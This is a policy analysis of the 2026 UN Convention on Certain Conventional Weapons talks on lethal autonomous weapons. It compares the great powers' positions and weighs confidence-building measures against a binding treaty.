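In 2023 the convention's members gave the expert group a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had agreed. The convention has 128 members, and consensus means only that none of them objected.

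The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarized the result the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that international humanitarian law applies, and calls for human judgment and control to ensure that states comply with it. It also contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life and requires that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

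The last of these could prevent some accidents, because a navy would need to test a drone thoroughly to know what it will do. But nothing in the chair's account requires one state to tell another about a test, deployment or malfunction. The definition also limits which incidents the text can address. In an earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the definition covered weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so an unarmed robot boat that rams a patrol ship because of a steering fault would fall outside it.

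France listed what was still missing, including legal reviews of modified systems, limits on how far a system may change the parameters of its own mission, and the technical details of test and evaluation. The American delegation also wanted more time to discuss when states should review modifications. These issues are close to the problem of software updates, which three years of talks did not resolve.

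Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The UNODA (2026) document list does include a revised draft dated September 3, one day before adoption. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, had backed the prohibitions in the July draft and warned against weakening the definition (ICRC, 2026). France nevertheless found clear prohibitions in the final version, while Türkiye stressed that the text created no new legal obligations.

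The table shows the three main powers' positions on each text. None of the texts includes rules for encounters between drones, advance notice of deployments or a channel for reporting accidents.

| Text | CBMs it contains | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | Exchange of lessons on reducing risk | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
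| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Testing, some published information, regular meetings | Launched it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | General support for CBMs; human control of nuclear decisions | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| General Assembly resolutions on military AI, 2024 and 2025 | Collected views, a report and a three-day exchange | Skipped the 2026 exchange | Did not oppose the first | Opposed the first |
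| A Coruña pathways, February 2026 | Testing, risk assessment, information on national oversight | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Geneva text, September 2026 | Measures to reduce risk during a weapon's life | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |

Unlike the summit texts, the Geneva text was accepted by all three powers, but only as material for further talks. Two months later, they had to decide the purpose of those talks.

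### "Elaborate", not "negotiate"

The convention's members met again in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty, had counted over 70 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Midway through the conference, the campaign announced that 98 states supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

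*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. A majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. Its supporters then made a series of concessions, first accepting an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 both had been removed.

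The group's December 2021 mandate was to elaborate "possible measures", and its final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". After five years, the members had not settled whether the instrument would be binding.

Russia's position is the clearest of the three. Its delegation said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Russia also wants to keep the subject within the convention, where it has a veto.

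The United States also opposed new binding rules, ThePrint reported in March 2026. But in September it was the only major power to refer directly to CBMs in its statement. It suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law to autonomous weapons, which would "serve as a confidence building and transparency measure". That would be useful, though it would cover legal practice, not where the drones are or what they will do. Three months earlier, Washington had skipped a UN meeting for exchanging views on military AI. It may prefer the Geneva group, which it praised at length, but other governments have some reason to wait to see whether it follows through.

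China's position is less clear. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them, and it has since defined the weapons it considers unacceptable so narrowly that few would qualify. In September 2026 it welcomed the expert group's report and said it supported further rules under the convention if everyone agreed on the mandate. Unlike Russia, it has not rejected new rules in principle, but it has not offered any of the practical measures the American proposers wanted.

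### First step or substitute

Supporters of CBMs start from what they think governments will accept. At the 2021 panel, Horowitz doubted that formal arms control could work for a general-purpose technology, since "it's not like we had arms control for electricity", but he thought states could still reduce the danger with openness and rules of the road. Vignard added that reliable verification was years away and that practical steps should not wait for it. On this view, the record since then is discouraging for a treaty but is weak evidence against CBMs, because nobody has tried the more specific ones.

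Those who want a treaty think the softer measures help its opponents, because a government that objects to binding limits can point to its declaration, its published principles and another round of talks as proof that it is acting responsibly. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned before the November conference that failing to take decisive action would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Panama's delegation questioned whether it was worth keeping an expert group that would repeat ten years of discussion, and proposed cutting it to five days of meetings if it had no mandate to negotiate. CBMs were never designed to address the concern about civilians, and two navies could follow every rule in an autonomous incidents agreement and still use machines that kill the wrong people in a war.

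How much CBMs compete with a treaty depends on how likely the treaty is. Suppose a treaty would prevent ten times as much harm as CBMs that states could adopt now. The CBMs are then worth adopting unless they lower the chance of a treaty by more than ten percentage points. They can't do that if the chance is only 5%, but they could if it is 50%, so a campaigner who thinks a treaty is close has good reason to be wary of them. The two sides therefore disagree partly about forecasts, though each tends to treat the dispute as one about principle.

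There is little evidence that CBMs lower the chance of a binding treaty. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention added CBMs to a treaty they already had, and the superpowers signed INCSEA at the same summit as the SALT accords. These cases show that CBMs and treaties can coexist, but not what happens when opponents of binding limits offer CBMs in their place. The treaty advocates' best evidence is that Russia and the United States, which both speak well of voluntary measures or national discretion, also did the most to weaken the November mandate. But both already opposed binding rules, and in Løvold's account they relied on their veto, not on any CBM.

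Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that a "ban or bust" debate hides points on which states might already agree. Brazil looked for such a point in a 2025 paper on a technical standard as a building block for confidence-building measures, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). Such a standard could serve both supporters and opponents of a ban, because a treaty would also need a common way to test whether a weapon does what its owner claims.

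Løvold expects governments that want binding rules to pursue them outside the convention, as others did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them could still restrain its members and make the weapons less acceptable, but it would not cover a Chinese drone that fires on an American ship. The countries that stay out would then have to answer the question Vignard raised in 2021 about what would fill the gap among them.
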